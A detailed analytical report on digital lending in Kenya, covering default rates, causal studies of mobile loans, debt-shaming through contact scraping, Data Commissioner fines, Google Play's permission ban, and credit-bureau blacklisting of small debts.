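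Digital loans probably explain less of the rise in default than press coverage suggests. *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used the same surveys to track each kind of loan. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of adults with a loan from a mobile provider, such as Fuliza, rose from 15.7% to 16.4%. The share with a mobile banking loan fell from 8.0% to 7.7%, and the share with an app loan stayed below 2%. Default rose by more than half while digital borrowing barely changed. The surveys may miss many app borrowers, since licensed digital lenders reported 6.74 million active accounts at the end of 2025. That would change the conclusion only if the surveys missed far more of them in 2024 than in 2021.

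The government's Hustler Fund is a likelier cause, because it did not exist during the 2021 survey. Mbaitu FM's *CBK Sounds Alarm Over Rising Loan Defaults, SACCO Strains* reports that 50.9% of the Fund's rural borrowers and 62.2% of its urban borrowers had failed to repay. Mwesigwa and colleagues put the Fund's share of non-performing loans above 68%, the highest in the country. But these defaults show little about commercial lenders, whose borrowers faced stronger pressure to repay.

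### Several loans at once, and betting

Many borrowers owe money to more than one lender. *Financial Health* (Spriggs and Kipkemboi, 2024), a study for the GSMA, is based on phone interviews with more than 500 borrowers in each of five countries. Kenyans typically borrowed more than twice a month from several providers. According to the study, 86% of borrowers in Kenya and 70% in Tanzania were delinquent, with several loans at different stages of non-payment at once. Loan repayments took an average of 15% to 34% of a household's monthly budget, depending on the country.

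These figures cover all kinds of loans and count late, partial and missed payments as well as defaults. Only 54% of the Kenyan borrowers had used digital credit in the past year. Those who had were more likely than the others to be behind on a loan, but also more likely to have savings. Spriggs and Kipkemboi could not tell whether digital credit gets people into arrears or people already in arrears turn to it. The GSMA had no obvious reason to exaggerate the arrears, since many of its members profit from digital credit.

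Borrowers who bet are more likely to have trouble repaying, in both older and newer data. In the 2017 survey, people who had recently bet by phone were about 24% more likely than similar borrowers to have paid late or defaulted, or about 12 percentage points, given an average chance of 50%. *An Empirical Analysis of the Determinants of Digital Credit Default in Kenya* (Nzomoi, Bowen and Ngonde, 2026) covers 6,571 digital borrowers from FinAccess 2024 and finds that the chance of default was about 8 points higher with gambling and 13 points higher with sickness. These are correlations, and some people may bet because they already owe money. They still give lenders some support for counting betting against an applicant. The stronger link with sickness also supports borrowers' own account that default often follows bad luck.

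### What happens to people who get a loan

None of this shows what would have happened without the loans. People already in difficulty are more likely to borrow, so simply comparing borrowers with everyone else would wrongly attribute earlier problems to the loans. Three research teams found better comparison groups. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019), later published in a journal as Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), studied M-Shwari in Kenya. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studied Kutchova, a bank loan offered through the phone company Airtel in Malawi. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied loans from a smartphone-app lender in Nigeria. Only M-Shwari is an East African product.

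| | Kenya | Malawi | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Just above and just below a score cut-off | Just above and just below a score cut-off | Random approval |
| People surveyed | 4,136 | about 4,000 | 1,618 |
| Time since access began | 18 to 24 months | 3 to 9 months | about 3 months |
| Typical loan | $5 | $1.40 | $15 |
| Charge | 7.5% for 30 days | 10% for 15 days | 15% to 22% a month |

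The Kenyan and Malawian studies use a method called regression discontinuity. M-Shwari gives each new customer a credit score, which the customer never sees, and at first lends only to people above a cut-off. A customer just above the line is almost the same as one just below it, apart from being able to borrow. The researchers estimate

Y = α + βD + γ₁(X − c) + γ₂(X − c)D

where *Y* is an outcome such as cutting back on spending, *X* is the score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for people above it and 0 for people below. The terms with γ fit a separate straight line on each side, and β is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. That gap is the estimated effect of being able to borrow.

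Among Kenyans just below the credit-score cutoff for a mobile loan, 46% had a loan of some kind. The share was 11 percentage points higher just above the cutoff, and the extra loans did not replace other borrowing. Almost 90% of households had suffered a shock, such as an illness or a lost job, in the previous six months. As a result, 68% of those below the cutoff had gone without something, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower above it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no effect on savings, assets or total consumption. They also tested whether the loans became a burden and found no increase in interest costs, which came to only 1.2% of a year's consumption for people with loans.

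The 6.3-point gain is fairly fragile. Its standard error is 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 12 points. Across the whole survey, 63% of people on each side of the eligibility cutoff had cut spending. The difference appears only when the researchers fit the two trend lines, so the result depends on those lines, as the method intends. The bank's records show that eligibility led only about 24 in every 100 people to borrow who would not otherwise have done so. If the whole gain came from borrowing, about a quarter of these people avoided cutting back thanks to loans averaging less than five dollars. Some of the benefit may instead have come from knowing that a loan was available.

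The study helps explain why few borrowers in the CGAP surveys named emergencies as a reason to borrow. A loan frees up money for other uses. The households Bharadwaj and colleagues studied often said they had spent their loans on emergencies, especially health, but only their education spending rose, with eligible households 5.8 percentage points more likely to spend anything on it. The researchers think these households would otherwise have cut school costs. Similarly, someone who spends a loan on groceries could have more money left for medicine.

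In Malawi, loan eligibility raised the share of people who were satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55%, but had no measurable effect on an index of financial security. Eligible people near the cut-off borrowed an average of only about $2 over the whole period, so neither a large benefit nor serious over-indebtedness was likely. Even so, borrowers repaid only 38% of loans on time. They repaid 47% late, repaid 4% in part, and never repaid 11%.

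The Nigerian study is a randomised trial, the most reliable design of the three, and its lender most resembles the app lenders in Kenya. The lender randomly assigned 46,937 new applicants to two groups, approving one group whatever their credit score and applying its usual cut-off to the other. About three months later, applicants whom the lender would otherwise have rejected scored 0.281 standard deviations higher on an index of life satisfaction and depression, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. That is a large effect compared with the average of about 0.1 that Björkegren and colleagues cite for the effect of cash transfers on mental health. They found no significant effect on income, spending, resilience to shocks or financial health, and larger first loans were no more beneficial than smaller ones.

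Two features of the trial probably make the loans look better than they were. First, the researchers texted every applicant an invitation to the survey, and the 1,618 people in the main analysis are about 3% of those invited. People avoiding the lender may have been less likely to reply. Second, borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so many had benefited from the money but not yet felt the cost of repaying it. The lender also charged no late fee.

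According to The Star (2025), a newer study used data on 20,092 borrowers from Tala in Kenya and focused on people the lender had approved at random although their credit profiles pointed to rejection. These borrowers' financial well-being improved significantly. Ngugi (2025), in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*, reports gains in income and employment. This is the most direct causal evidence on an East African app lender, and it goes against the assumption that the people a model rejects are the ones a loan would hurt. But the data came from the lender, and the researchers measured well-being through mobile phone data, which would probably not show that someone had skipped meals to repay.

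Robinson, Park and Blumenstock's 2023 review, *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, found little evidence of consistent benefits, although two evaluations reported positive effects. Innovations for Poverty Action's review, *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, notes that causal studies have not found clear negative effects, but advises policymakers to consider broader evidence because of the dangers in poorly regulated markets.

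### How small average gains can coexist with serious harm

All of these studies estimate averages, and an average gain can hide large losses. In the Nigerian trial, only 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. If the borrowers who never defaulted gained 0.5 standard deviations of well-being and those who did lost 0.45, the average would be 0.77 × 0.5 − 0.23 × 0.45, or about 0.28, the same as the effect the researchers found. They did not measure the two groups separately, so these gains and losses are only an illustration, but their result is compatible with nearly a quarter of borrowers ending up much worse off.

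The studies could also easily miss harm to a smaller group. The main M-Shwari result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so an effect has to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If M-Shwari had pushed three in every hundred eligible customers into selling their belongings, the study would probably have reported no effect.

The M-Shwari and Malawi results also apply only to people near the cut-off. In Kenya these people made up about 15% of new accounts. In Malawi the cut-off was strict, and only about 44,000 of the 590,000 customers scored were eligible, so the study covers people whom the lender considered fairly good risks. Some Kenyans below the cut-off qualified later, and 21% had an M-Shwari loan when interviewed. The Kenyan study therefore compares people who could borrow early with people who could borrow late or not at all.

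Each study also looks at access to one lender, but people often become over-indebted by borrowing from several. A KSh 500 loan that does no harm to someone without other debts may do a good deal of harm to someone who already has four. The M-Shwari interviews ended in January 2017, before most of today's licensed lenders had entered the market. A study of how another loan affects people who already have several would be more relevant to the Kenyans whom Spriggs and Kipkemboi interviewed, but nobody seems to have done one.

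Effects may also vary by product, so a result for M-Shwari, a bank product, may not hold for the harshest apps. Kirui and colleagues pooled FinAccess data from 2019, 2021 and 2024 to compare users of each product with non-users of similar income, education, work and location. App borrowers were 6.5 percentage points less likely than similar non-users to make their money last between paydays, and 4.3 points less likely to save for emergencies. Users of mobile banking loans were 4.3 points more likely to be able to raise emergency money and showed no such weaknesses. Users of loans from mobile providers, such as Fuliza, differed little from similar non-users on most measures.

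This pattern fits the view that apps do more harm than bank products, but it is weak evidence that the apps are the cause. People whose money runs out may turn to apps because banks refuse them. The researchers also adjusted for past defaults, which could hide part of the harm if an app loan caused the default. Only about 370 of the 20,871 people interviewed in 2024 used the apps, and they did slightly better than non-users on one measure, access to emergency funds.

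In the 2017 survey, 14% of people whose latest digital loan was from M-Shwari had defaulted at some time, compared with 8% of those who last borrowed from another lender. M-Shwari was open to anyone with a basic phone, while app lenders' customers needed smartphones and were probably better off. M-Shwari's bank loans were cheaper, but even a cheaper loan can be too much for someone with almost no spare income.

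### The lenders' case

The evidence largely supports lenders' claim that they give credit to people whom banks ignored. Gubbins and Totolo estimated that digital lending had given 2.55 million Kenyans access to credit that they might not otherwise have used. The estimate is rough because they assumed that digital borrowers would otherwise have followed the same trend as phone owners who never took a digital loan, and those people may want less credit. The M-Shwari study reached the same conclusion by a better method. Borrowers also tend to find the loans useful. More than 70% of digital borrowers in Kenya and 67% in Tanzania told Spriggs and Kipkemboi's interviewers that the loans had at least met their urgent needs. In Nigeria, 94% said they did not regret borrowing.

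The second argument is that high prices reflect high risk. In Malawi, researchers had the lender's records, which show that it got back on average about 105% of what it lent, including all fees and penalties. On loans of about $1.40, that left about 5% to cover staff, scoring and the cost of funds. Defaults used up much of the fee income, as the break-even sums in the previous section suggest. Other credit in Malawi was not always cheaper. Moneylenders charged about 36% over two months, while a Kutchova borrower who ran up every late fee paid 32.5%. Savings groups charged a little over 20% for about the same period, and friends and family charged about 6% a month.

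However, risk does not explain all of the charges. Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5%, but borrowers paid 12.5% after the first deadline and another 10% after the second. The system recovered about a fifth of late loans within a day of the deadline by taking the money from the borrower's mobile money account. These borrowers could have paid on time and were charged for forgetting.

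An experiment by Brailovskaya and colleagues suggests that disclosure alone would not prevent much default, although lenders also say that customers know what they are doing and that clear information is enough to protect them. The researchers gave a random group of eligible customers a 15-minute automated phone lesson on interest, due dates and late fees. The lesson improved their knowledge by 0.32 standard deviations, but the share who took a loan rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 40.6%, and the share who had defaulted within nine months rose by 1.6 points, from 19.7%. Some customers may have expected the loans to cost more than they did. The lesson understated the late fee because the researchers had relied on the published terms, so a fully accurate one might have put more people off.

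Lenders have some reason of their own to avoid lending to people who can't afford it, because they lose money on loans that are never repaid. When Airtel advertised Kutchova in July 2019, customers took more than 2,000 loans in one day, and the lender recovered less than it had lent to the borrowers the campaign attracted. But its most profitable customers were those who paid late and incurred the fees. Brailovskaya and colleagues expected later versions of the scoring model to take this into account, which would mean favouring applicants who are likely to struggle and then pay.

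## How did borrowers' phone contacts become a means of collecting debts?

Some app lenders had little hold on borrowers who defaulted, so they put pressure on them through other people. They copied the address book from the borrower's phone to their own servers, a practice called contact scraping. When a payment was late, they told relatives, friends or employers about the debt, or threatened to, which is known as debt-shaming. Many of the people they harassed had never borrowed. Nearly all the evidence comes from Kenya, where borrowers' accounts, tests of the apps and rulings by the data protection regulator, the Data Commissioner, all point to these practices. Nobody seems to have measured how many borrowers were affected.

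### From the address book to the phone call

After a new borrower installs the app and registers, it makes a series of requests for access to the phone. Android, which runs on most Kenyan smartphones, requires an app to get permission before reading the contacts, but an app with that permission can read every entry. Borrowers can refuse, though many feel they have little choice. For *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Munyendo, Acar and Aviv (2022) interviewed 20 Kenyan users of loan apps, and half said they were uncomfortable with the permissions but would still grant them to get the loan.

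Ordinary program code then reads the address book and sends it to the lender, with no model or employee involved. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) tested how this works in about 435 Android loan apps from Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines. The researchers searched each app's code for ways personal data could leave the phone and found them in 166 apps, 14 of which could send contacts. They then ran the 148 of these apps that would start on a monitored phone. Thirty-seven began sending personal data as soon as the researchers granted permission, before anyone had registered or asked for a loan. Most of the 37 sent only the phone's location, but six sent several kinds of data, such as contacts, text messages and lists of installed apps.

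These are totals for all five countries, so they don't show how common the practice is in Kenya. They are also minimums, because the researchers had no real identity documents to register with and could not see what the apps did after someone applied for a loan or missed a payment.

Lenders said they collected contacts for credit scoring, the only step that uses a model. According to ThisDay's *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019), Tala's chief executive said that people who save their contacts under both first and last names are more likely to repay. But an app could count those contacts on the phone and send the lender only the total, without any phone numbers. Akanji and colleagues also found apps that lend without asking for any sensitive permission, so contacts are probably not essential to scoring. The full list is much more useful for finding people to call about a debt than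 for scoring.

When a borrower misses the due date, the lender's staff start calling and texting. In an early case described by Coda Story, OKash texted late payers' friends and relatives, asking them to "kindly inform" the borrower about the debt. Later messages were much harsher. The published cases don't show how many of the texts staff wrote and how many software sent in bulk. Both methods require only a list of numbers and a standard message, and nothing in the cases suggests that a model chose whom to contact.

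People therefore carried out the most damaging step, using data that the apps had collected for another purpose. The model mattered mainly because it gave lenders a reason to ask for that data.

### Guarantors who never agreed

Lenders can also get a relative's number without scraping the phone, because many application forms ask for an emergency contact, referee or guarantor. An emergency contact has no duty to repay the loan, and a guarantor has one only if they agreed to it. Lenders often told neither of them that the borrower had given their number, and they first heard about the loan when a collector called.

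Kim and Duvendack (2025), in *Fintech for the poor?*, argue that having customers enter their contacts' numbers lets lenders get round Kenya's rules for digital lenders, which forbid unauthorised calls to a customer's contacts. The lender can then say that it obtained the numbers legally. But a borrower who agrees to share his own data can't consent on his sister's behalf to calls about his debts.

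A lender could cheaply get an emergency contact's agreement by texting the person a code and using the number only if they reply with it. OKash told users as early as 2020 that it verified the emergency contact they named, according to *Privacy and Data Protection Practices of Digital Lending Apps in Kenya* (2021), a report by CIPIT, a law research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. It is unclear whether OKash asked for the person's agreement or only checked that the number worked.

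### What the studies found

CIPIT listed the permissions required by seven leading apps, including three from banks. All seven could read the phone's contacts and location. Branch could also record sound through the microphone, and OKash could change calendar entries and email the guests. Kenyan law bans intercepting the data that apps send to other companies, so CIPIT could only record which servers the apps connected to when they started.

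The banks' apps had the contacts permission too, possibly so that customers could choose someone to send money to. The permission alone is therefore poor evidence of abuse, because it shows only that an app can read a borrower's contacts. Interviews and complaints are needed to establish what the lender did with them.

Munyendo and colleagues interviewed participants by phone or WhatsApp in July 2021. They also checked the eight loan apps most common among those participants, and all eight required access to contacts, texts, location and storage. The apps had privacy policies, but participants said that lenders had called their contacts even though the policies did not mention this use. An earlier review of 51 digital lenders found that their policies often failed to disclose data that their apps gathered, according to *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated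 Mobile Money Services* (2024).

Seventeen of the 20 borrowers thought that lenders wanted their contacts in order to call or text those people after a default. This had already happened to some. When one woman owed KSh 6,000, the lender called her father-in-law and then sent him "countless messages" until she had to apologise to him. Another borrower said that collectors threatened to take the money from the contacts' phones. Nine participants objected that their contacts had played no part in the loan, and five feared for their reputations.

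Tala's founder had said that customers had no privacy concerns because they grant the permissions willingly. The interviews cast doubt on this, since people who urgently need money may accept terms they strongly dislike. But the sample of 20 was too small to show how common the calls were. The participants were mostly young and employed, and 17 had a university degree. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal referrals, which could have attracted people with a grievance. The researchers warn against generalising from their numbers.

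Kim and Duvendack interviewed a poorer group, 30 borrowers in four of Nairobi's informal settlements. Most ran small businesses such as kiosks and tailor's shops. Of the 30, 24 had repaid late and 13 had defaulted. Almost half felt harassed by daily calls and messages. Some said lenders had called a husband, a younger brother, friends or acquaintances. One man heard that the police would arrest him, and another went into hiding after lenders said they would stalk him until he paid.

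This sample was also recruited through referrals, so "almost half" is only a rough sign of how common harassment is among poorer borrowers in trouble. Kim and Duvendack also report that some lenders admitted to sending relatives threatening messages and justified tougher collection by citing a surge in defaults. But the paper says that none of the app lenders agreed to an interview, so it is hard to tell who made the admission.

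The two studies used similar methods, and their participants, though quite different, reported the same things. The practice is therefore unlikely to have been confined to a few rogue lenders or one kind of borrower. Estimating its scale well would require a representative survey asking people whether a lender had ever called them about someone else's loan.

Debt-shaming is older than lending apps. Kim and Duvendack cite research on Indian microfinance, where lenders posted overdue notices on borrowers' doors. In Kenya, a microfinance institution had to pay a borrower KSh 200,000 after it emailed his payslips and bank statements to a shared bank address and sent his information to his colleagues and guarantor, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients’ Financial Data Without Consent*. The apps made debt-shaming cheaper and gave lenders the phone numbers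 of people the borrower would never have named.

### How severe the harm became

The evidence from Kenya shows embarrassment, fear and damaged relationships. Several of Kim and Duvendack's interviewees said that repeated calls had affected their mental health, and one woman believed the lender was trying to keep her from sleeping. Many turned off their phones, and shopkeepers who take payments through M-Pesa probably lost sales as a result.

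The evidence linking harassment to suicide is weaker and comes from outside East Africa. Akanji and colleagues cite reports of suicides among loan-app users in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. These reports can show that lenders harassed someone who later died, but they rarely separate the effect of the harassment from that of the debt or the troubles that led the person to borrow. The link is plausible, and regulators have good reason to take it seriously, but no study appears to have tested it, and none of the Kenyan research discussed here documents a death.

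Borrowers receive a loan and tap "allow", but people who never borrowed are harmed and get nothing in return. The father-in-law had no chance to refuse, and being careful with his own phone would not have prevented the calls. Studies of borrowers' welfare, like those in the previous section, would miss this harm because they do not follow the people in borrowers' address books.

### The Data Commissioner's cases

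Most of what is known about individual lenders comes from complaints to the Data Commissioner, who can order a company to change its practices, fine it if it doesn't comply, and award compensation. A third of the Commissioner's rulings in 2024 involved digital financial companies, according to Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing*.

Whitepath, the company behind the apps Instarcash and Zuricash, is the best-known case. According to The Star's *Digital credit provider fined Sh5m for personal data breach* (2023), the Commissioner received close to 150 complaints that the apps had read people's contacts and were sending those contacts unwanted texts, and said that Whitepath's staff were harassing the complainants and their contacts. The Commissioner ordered changes on 10 January 2023 and, when Whitepath did not comply, fined it KSh 5 million that April, the largest fine the law allows.

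Complaints continued after the fine, and in September 2023 the Commissioner ruled against Whitepath again, this time over threatening calls and messages to people whose numbers it had taken from customers' phones. Odhiambo's summary of that decision lists a KSh 5 million fine, but this is probably the one from April.

In November 2024, a Whitepath collector called a man and told him he was the guarantor of a loan in default, though he had never agreed to guarantee one. He told the company to stop, but the calls continued, and Whitepath didn't answer the Commissioner's questions. The Commissioner ordered it to pay KSh 250,000 and erase the man's data, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use*. The payment was a twentieth of the first fine, even though Whitepath had already broken the same law.

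Mulla Pride, which ran KeCredit and FairKash, received a more detailed order. According to Kenya Law's *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), complainants said that its apps had read people's phones without proper grounds and sent harassing texts to their contacts, and that the company had demanded repayment of loans already settled or never taken. In August 2023 the Commissioner gave the company 30 days to fix the problems. Mulla Pride replied that it was training staff and that a system for verifying referees was nearly ready. The Commissioner wanted proof, received none, and fined it KSh 2,975,000 in September. Clyde & Co's *Data protection compliance in Kenya* (2023) describes a fine of the same amount that month against an unnamed lender, for threatening messages and calls to people whose numbers it had got from others.

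Mulla Pride argued in the High Court that the process had been secret and unfair, and that the Commissioner had imposed different fines for similar offences. The court dismissed the case in July 2025 without deciding whether these claims were true. The law provides for an appeal against a fine, but Mulla Pride had filed a constitutional petition instead.

The Zerox case shows how collectors used emergency contacts. In March 2024 a woman complained that Zerox, the company behind the app Asapkash, kept calling her about a relative's unpaid loan. She told the callers the loan was not hers and blocked several numbers, but calls came from new ones. Zerox replied that the relative had named her as an emergency contact and that it had sent her a one-time code with which to accept or refuse the role, but it could not produce any evidence of the code. *Digital lender fined KES 500,000 for unlawful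 contact in loan recovery dispute* (Murimi, 2024) reports that the Commissioner awarded her KSh 500,000 and gave Zerox 30 days to take steps such as encrypting emergency contacts' details so that collectors could not misuse them. The ruling sensibly puts the burden of proof on the lender, since someone can hardly prove that she never received a text.

Ceres Tech lends through several apps, and its best-known case was about marketing. Three people complained that its RocketPesa app had sent them promotional messages and calls without their consent, and in January 2024 the Commissioner ordered it to pay KSh 2.6 million, according to a summary by MZIZI Africa. Ceres Tech asked the High Court to review the decision. The court struck out the application in October 2024 because the company, like Mulla Pride, had not used the appeal that the law provides. (Business Daily reported a High Court ruling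 on the same award in late 2025, which is either a second case or a mistake about the date.)

Other complaints against Ceres Tech did concern debts. MZIZI Africa reports that the Commissioner found a violation after a man complained that the company's Chapaa Loan app had contacted him about a loan he had never agreed to guarantee. RocketPesa had to pay KSh 700,000 after demanding repayment from someone who had not borrowed. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued ruling in investigation into Ceres Tech Limited* dates that ruling to January 2025.

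A third complaint, about the company's Lemon Cash app, failed. A man said he kept getting calls about a loan for which he had not agreed to be a guarantor or emergency contact, but nobody could prove that the calls came from Ceres Tech. According to MZIZI Africa's summary, the Commissioner also found the company liable for obstruction because it had withheld access to its system. That system probably held the records that could have settled the complaint. A lender that calls from changing numbers and withholds its logs can therefore defeat a complaint that may well be true, so the number of successful cases understates the number of victims.

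### Were the fines large enough to matter?

Business Daily reported that in 2025 the authorities awarded more than KSh 13 million in fines and damages over unwanted contact by companies of all kinds. Licensed digital lenders had KSh 110.1 billion in outstanding loans at the end of that year. If they earned only 10% on those loans, their income was about KSh 11 billion, and the penalties were roughly 0.1% of that, even if lenders paid all of them.

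No revenue figures for Whitepath or Mulla Pride seem to be public, but the law caps fines at KSh 5 million or, for a business, 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The table shows how this cap applies to lenders of different sizes.

| Yearly turnover | Highest fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| KSh 100 million | KSh 1 million | 1% |
| KSh 500 million | KSh 5 million | 1% |
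| KSh 5 billion | KSh 5 million | 0.1% |

The more a lender earns above KSh 500 million, the less the fine matters to it. A lender's turnover can't be inferred from the size of its fine, because the Commissioner's lawyer argued in the Mulla Pride case that the 1% limit doesn't protect a company that fails to prove its turnover.

A fine can also be compared with what a lender gains by collecting more from defaulters. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans of KSh 1,000 each, recovering 30% of the defaulted principal added KSh 30,000 to the lender's profit. If all of that recovery came from pressure on contacts, the lender would need about 167,000 such loans to earn back a KSh 5 million fine. A fine of that size is a serious cost for a small app but a minor one for a lender with millions of loans.

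Enforcement is also a weaker deterrent because the Commissioner fines a lender for failing to comply with an order. A lender can therefore harass people until an order arrives, then stop and pay no fine. Victims can get compensation without an earlier order, but only if they complain. The amounts vary widely. Whitepath's first fine works out at about KSh 33,000 per complaint, while the three people who received RocketPesa's marketing messages got about KSh 870,000 each if they shared the award equally. It is hard to see why unwanted advertising should cost a lender so much more than threats.

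Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) attributes the Commissioner's slow progress to limited resources and legal loopholes. Larger fines would help, but lenders must also expect to be caught.

### Google Play's ban

Google runs the main Android app store, so it can act against every loan app there at once. It first required Kenyan loan apps to prove they had a Central Bank licence. In April 2023 it announced that personal loan apps could no longer access users' contacts or photos from 31 May, according to Business Today's *Data commissioner hits loan apps with Ksh5 million fine*. The ban now covers eight Android permissions, which also include precise location, phone numbers and the list of installed apps.

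Akanji and colleagues checked how well the ban was working in July 2025. Of 33 Kenyan apps from licensed lenders, 15 still requested at least one permission that Google prohibits, and 13 requested one that the researchers considered contrary to Kenyan rules:

- Nine apps broke both sets of rules.
- Six broke only Google's, mostly by asking for access to stored files.
- Four broke only Kenya's. Two of them asked for the call log, and two for the list of accounts on the phone.
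- Fourteen broke neither.

The researchers' figure of 13 includes every app that asked for a relevant permission. Kenya's rule forbids lenders to use contacts for debt collection, so these apps could have broken the rule but may not have done so.

The same figures suggest that the ban partly worked. An app that asks to read contacts breaks both sets of rules, so at most nine of the 33 apps can have asked for them. A few years earlier, all of the apps that CIPIT and Munyendo and colleagues checked did. The comparison is rough because the older studies looked at the most popular apps and the newer one at licensed lenders' apps, but the fall is large. Licensing in Kenya may also have contributed.

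Lenders can still get around Google's ban on reading contacts. The eight permissions Google prohibits do not include access to call logs, which show whom a borrower speaks to most often and may be more useful to a debt collector than the full address book. Some lenders also distribute apps through other websites or social media, where Google's rules don't apply. The ban also doesn't cover address books that lenders copied before it took effect.

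Google has also enforced its policy loosely. Every Android app has to list the permissions it requests, so a simple automatic check would find banned permissions. Akanji and colleagues think Google relies mainly on developers' declarations and complaints. After they reported their results, Google removed 93 apps across the five countries.

Google's rule also doesn't cover a phone number that the borrower types into a form. Early complaints against Whitepath were about scraped contacts, but its 2024 case and the Zerox case, both after the ban, were about people whom the lender had listed as a guarantor or an emergency contact. Two cases are too few to prove that lenders changed their method, but a lender that wanted to keep calling relatives would have had good reason to change.

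## How did small defaults shut people out of credit?

Until 2020, a Kenyan lender could report an unpaid debt of any size to a credit bureau, and many other lenders would then refuse the borrower. The bureau's record of a default is called a negative listing, though Kenyans usually call it blacklisting. Millions of people were listed, often for debts of less than ten dollars. How often a listing led to someone being refused a loan or a job is much less clear, because the published figures cover only the listings.

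### From a late loan to a refusal

The process starts when a loan becomes non-performing. Under the Kenya Gazette's *Credit Reference Bureau Regulations 2020* (2020), this happens once the borrower is 90 days late on a bank loan or 30 days late on a microfinance bank's loan, whatever the reason for the delay.

The lender must warn the borrower at least 30 days before it sends a negative report, unless the loan contract sets a shorter period. This is a weak protection because the lender writes the contract. The earlier 2013 rules also required a month's notice, but lenders mostly didn't give it, according to MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), a consultancy's analysis of credit bureau records on 16.4 million digital loans.

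Lenders typically sent credit bureaus a file once a month. Other lenders could have used the full record to judge an applicant, but MicroSave found that many only checked whether the applicant had a negative listing. That check didn't distinguish a KSh 200 default from a KSh 200,000 one.

The bureau keeps a record of a default for five years after the borrower settles the debt, so someone who cleared a KSh 1,500 debt in January 2021 had a record until January 2026. If the borrower never pays, the five years never begin. The lender has to update the entry as soon as the borrower pays, but that doesn't help if the next lender refuses anyone who has ever defaulted.

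Borrowers who had paid could buy a clearance certificate from a credit bureau to prove it. In 2019 this cost about $22, a fifth of an average household's monthly income and more than twice the KSh 1,000 loan in the earlier example. Lenders often wanted a clean record before granting a large loan such as a mortgage, and employers often wanted one before hiring. The regulations let banks check job applicants' records with a bureau directly, and other employers can do so with the applicant's written consent. A small default could therefore make it harder to find work and repay the debt.

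A borrower can dispute an entry, which must be removed if the lender doesn't investigate within 21 days. But the bureau may charge the borrower for the investigation if the complaint is wrong, which probably discourages people who are unsure of the facts.

### How many people, and for how little

The available counts differ in date and scope. Nation's *Easy digital loans drive Kenyans into multiple debt* gives figures from TransUnion, one of Kenya's three credit bureaus. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a count of records that the governor of the Central Bank of Kenya published in April 2020. The bank's *Credit Repair Framework* (2022) gives a count of people.

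| Date | Negative listings | For very small sums | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.7 million people | about 400,000 under KSh 200 | Nation |
| March 2017 | about 10% of adults | nearly 1 million under KSh 1,000 | Business Daily (opinion column) |
| Loans from 2016 to 2018 | 2.2 million digital borrowers | 838,840 under $10 | MicroSave |
| 2018 | over 3.5 million people | not given | Business Daily (opinion column) |
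| April 2020 | 42 million records | 13 million under KSh 1,000 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| November 2022 | 4.2 million people with phone loans from banks | not given | Central Bank of Kenya |

The 2.7 million figure had already appeared in Microfinance Gateway's *Where Credit Is Due* (2017), so later publications that quote it are repeating an old count. It seems to cover everyone whom lenders had reported for paying late, though some publications describe all 2.7 million as digital borrowers.

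MicroSave says that about half of its 2.2 million borrowers owed less than $10, but the 838,840 who did are only 38% of that total. The "half" comes from a breakdown by balance that adds up to about 1.7 million people. The difference may be partly due to loans that lenders had flagged as non-performing although nothing was owed on them.

The 42 million records are probably individual loans, and more than one bureau may have a record of the same loan. They can't each be a different person, since Kenya has fewer than 30 million adults.

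The 2022 count is the most useful because it comes from the regulator and counts people. These borrowers owed KSh 30 billion in total, or about KSh 7,100 on average. Their debts made up only 0.8% of all bank lending but damaged millions of credit records.

Some of the listings were wrong. MicroSave found 213,642 digital loans that had a negative listing but did not meet the definition of non-performing, equal to about 8% of the 2.65 million loans that met it. Only 308 loans had the opposite error, so almost all the mistakes hurt borrowers. MicroSave also found 191,765 loans marked as non-performing with a balance of zero, which may overlap with the first group. These checks only catch entries that contradict themselves, so they miss loans that a fraudster took out in someone else's name and didn't repay. The victim often learns about such a loan only from the listing.

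*Promises and pitfalls of digital credit*, by Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff, uses a national survey from late 2018 that asked 2,194 recent borrowers whether they had defaulted or been blacklisted in the past year. Digital credit accounted for 90% of the blacklistings. Among digital borrowers, 5.3% reported being blacklisted, compared with 1.4% of people with conventional bank or government loans and 0.1% of those who had borrowed from savings cooperatives and similar groups.

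Digital borrowers defaulted about twice as often as bank borrowers, and their lenders also seem to have reported defaults more readily. Digital lenders reported 38% of defaults, against 23% for banks and 2% for cooperatives. The gap with banks could be due to chance, because the survey found few bank defaults, but the gap with cooperatives is too large for that. Digital lenders may report more because they have few other ways to make people pay.

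The survey probably understates how many borrowers were blacklisted. In MicroSave's records, 38% of digital borrowers had at least one non-performing loan over three years, while only 5.3% of people surveyed reported a blacklisting. The longer period explains part of the difference, and some people may have been ashamed to report a listing, but many probably didn't know they had one.

### The corrections of 2020

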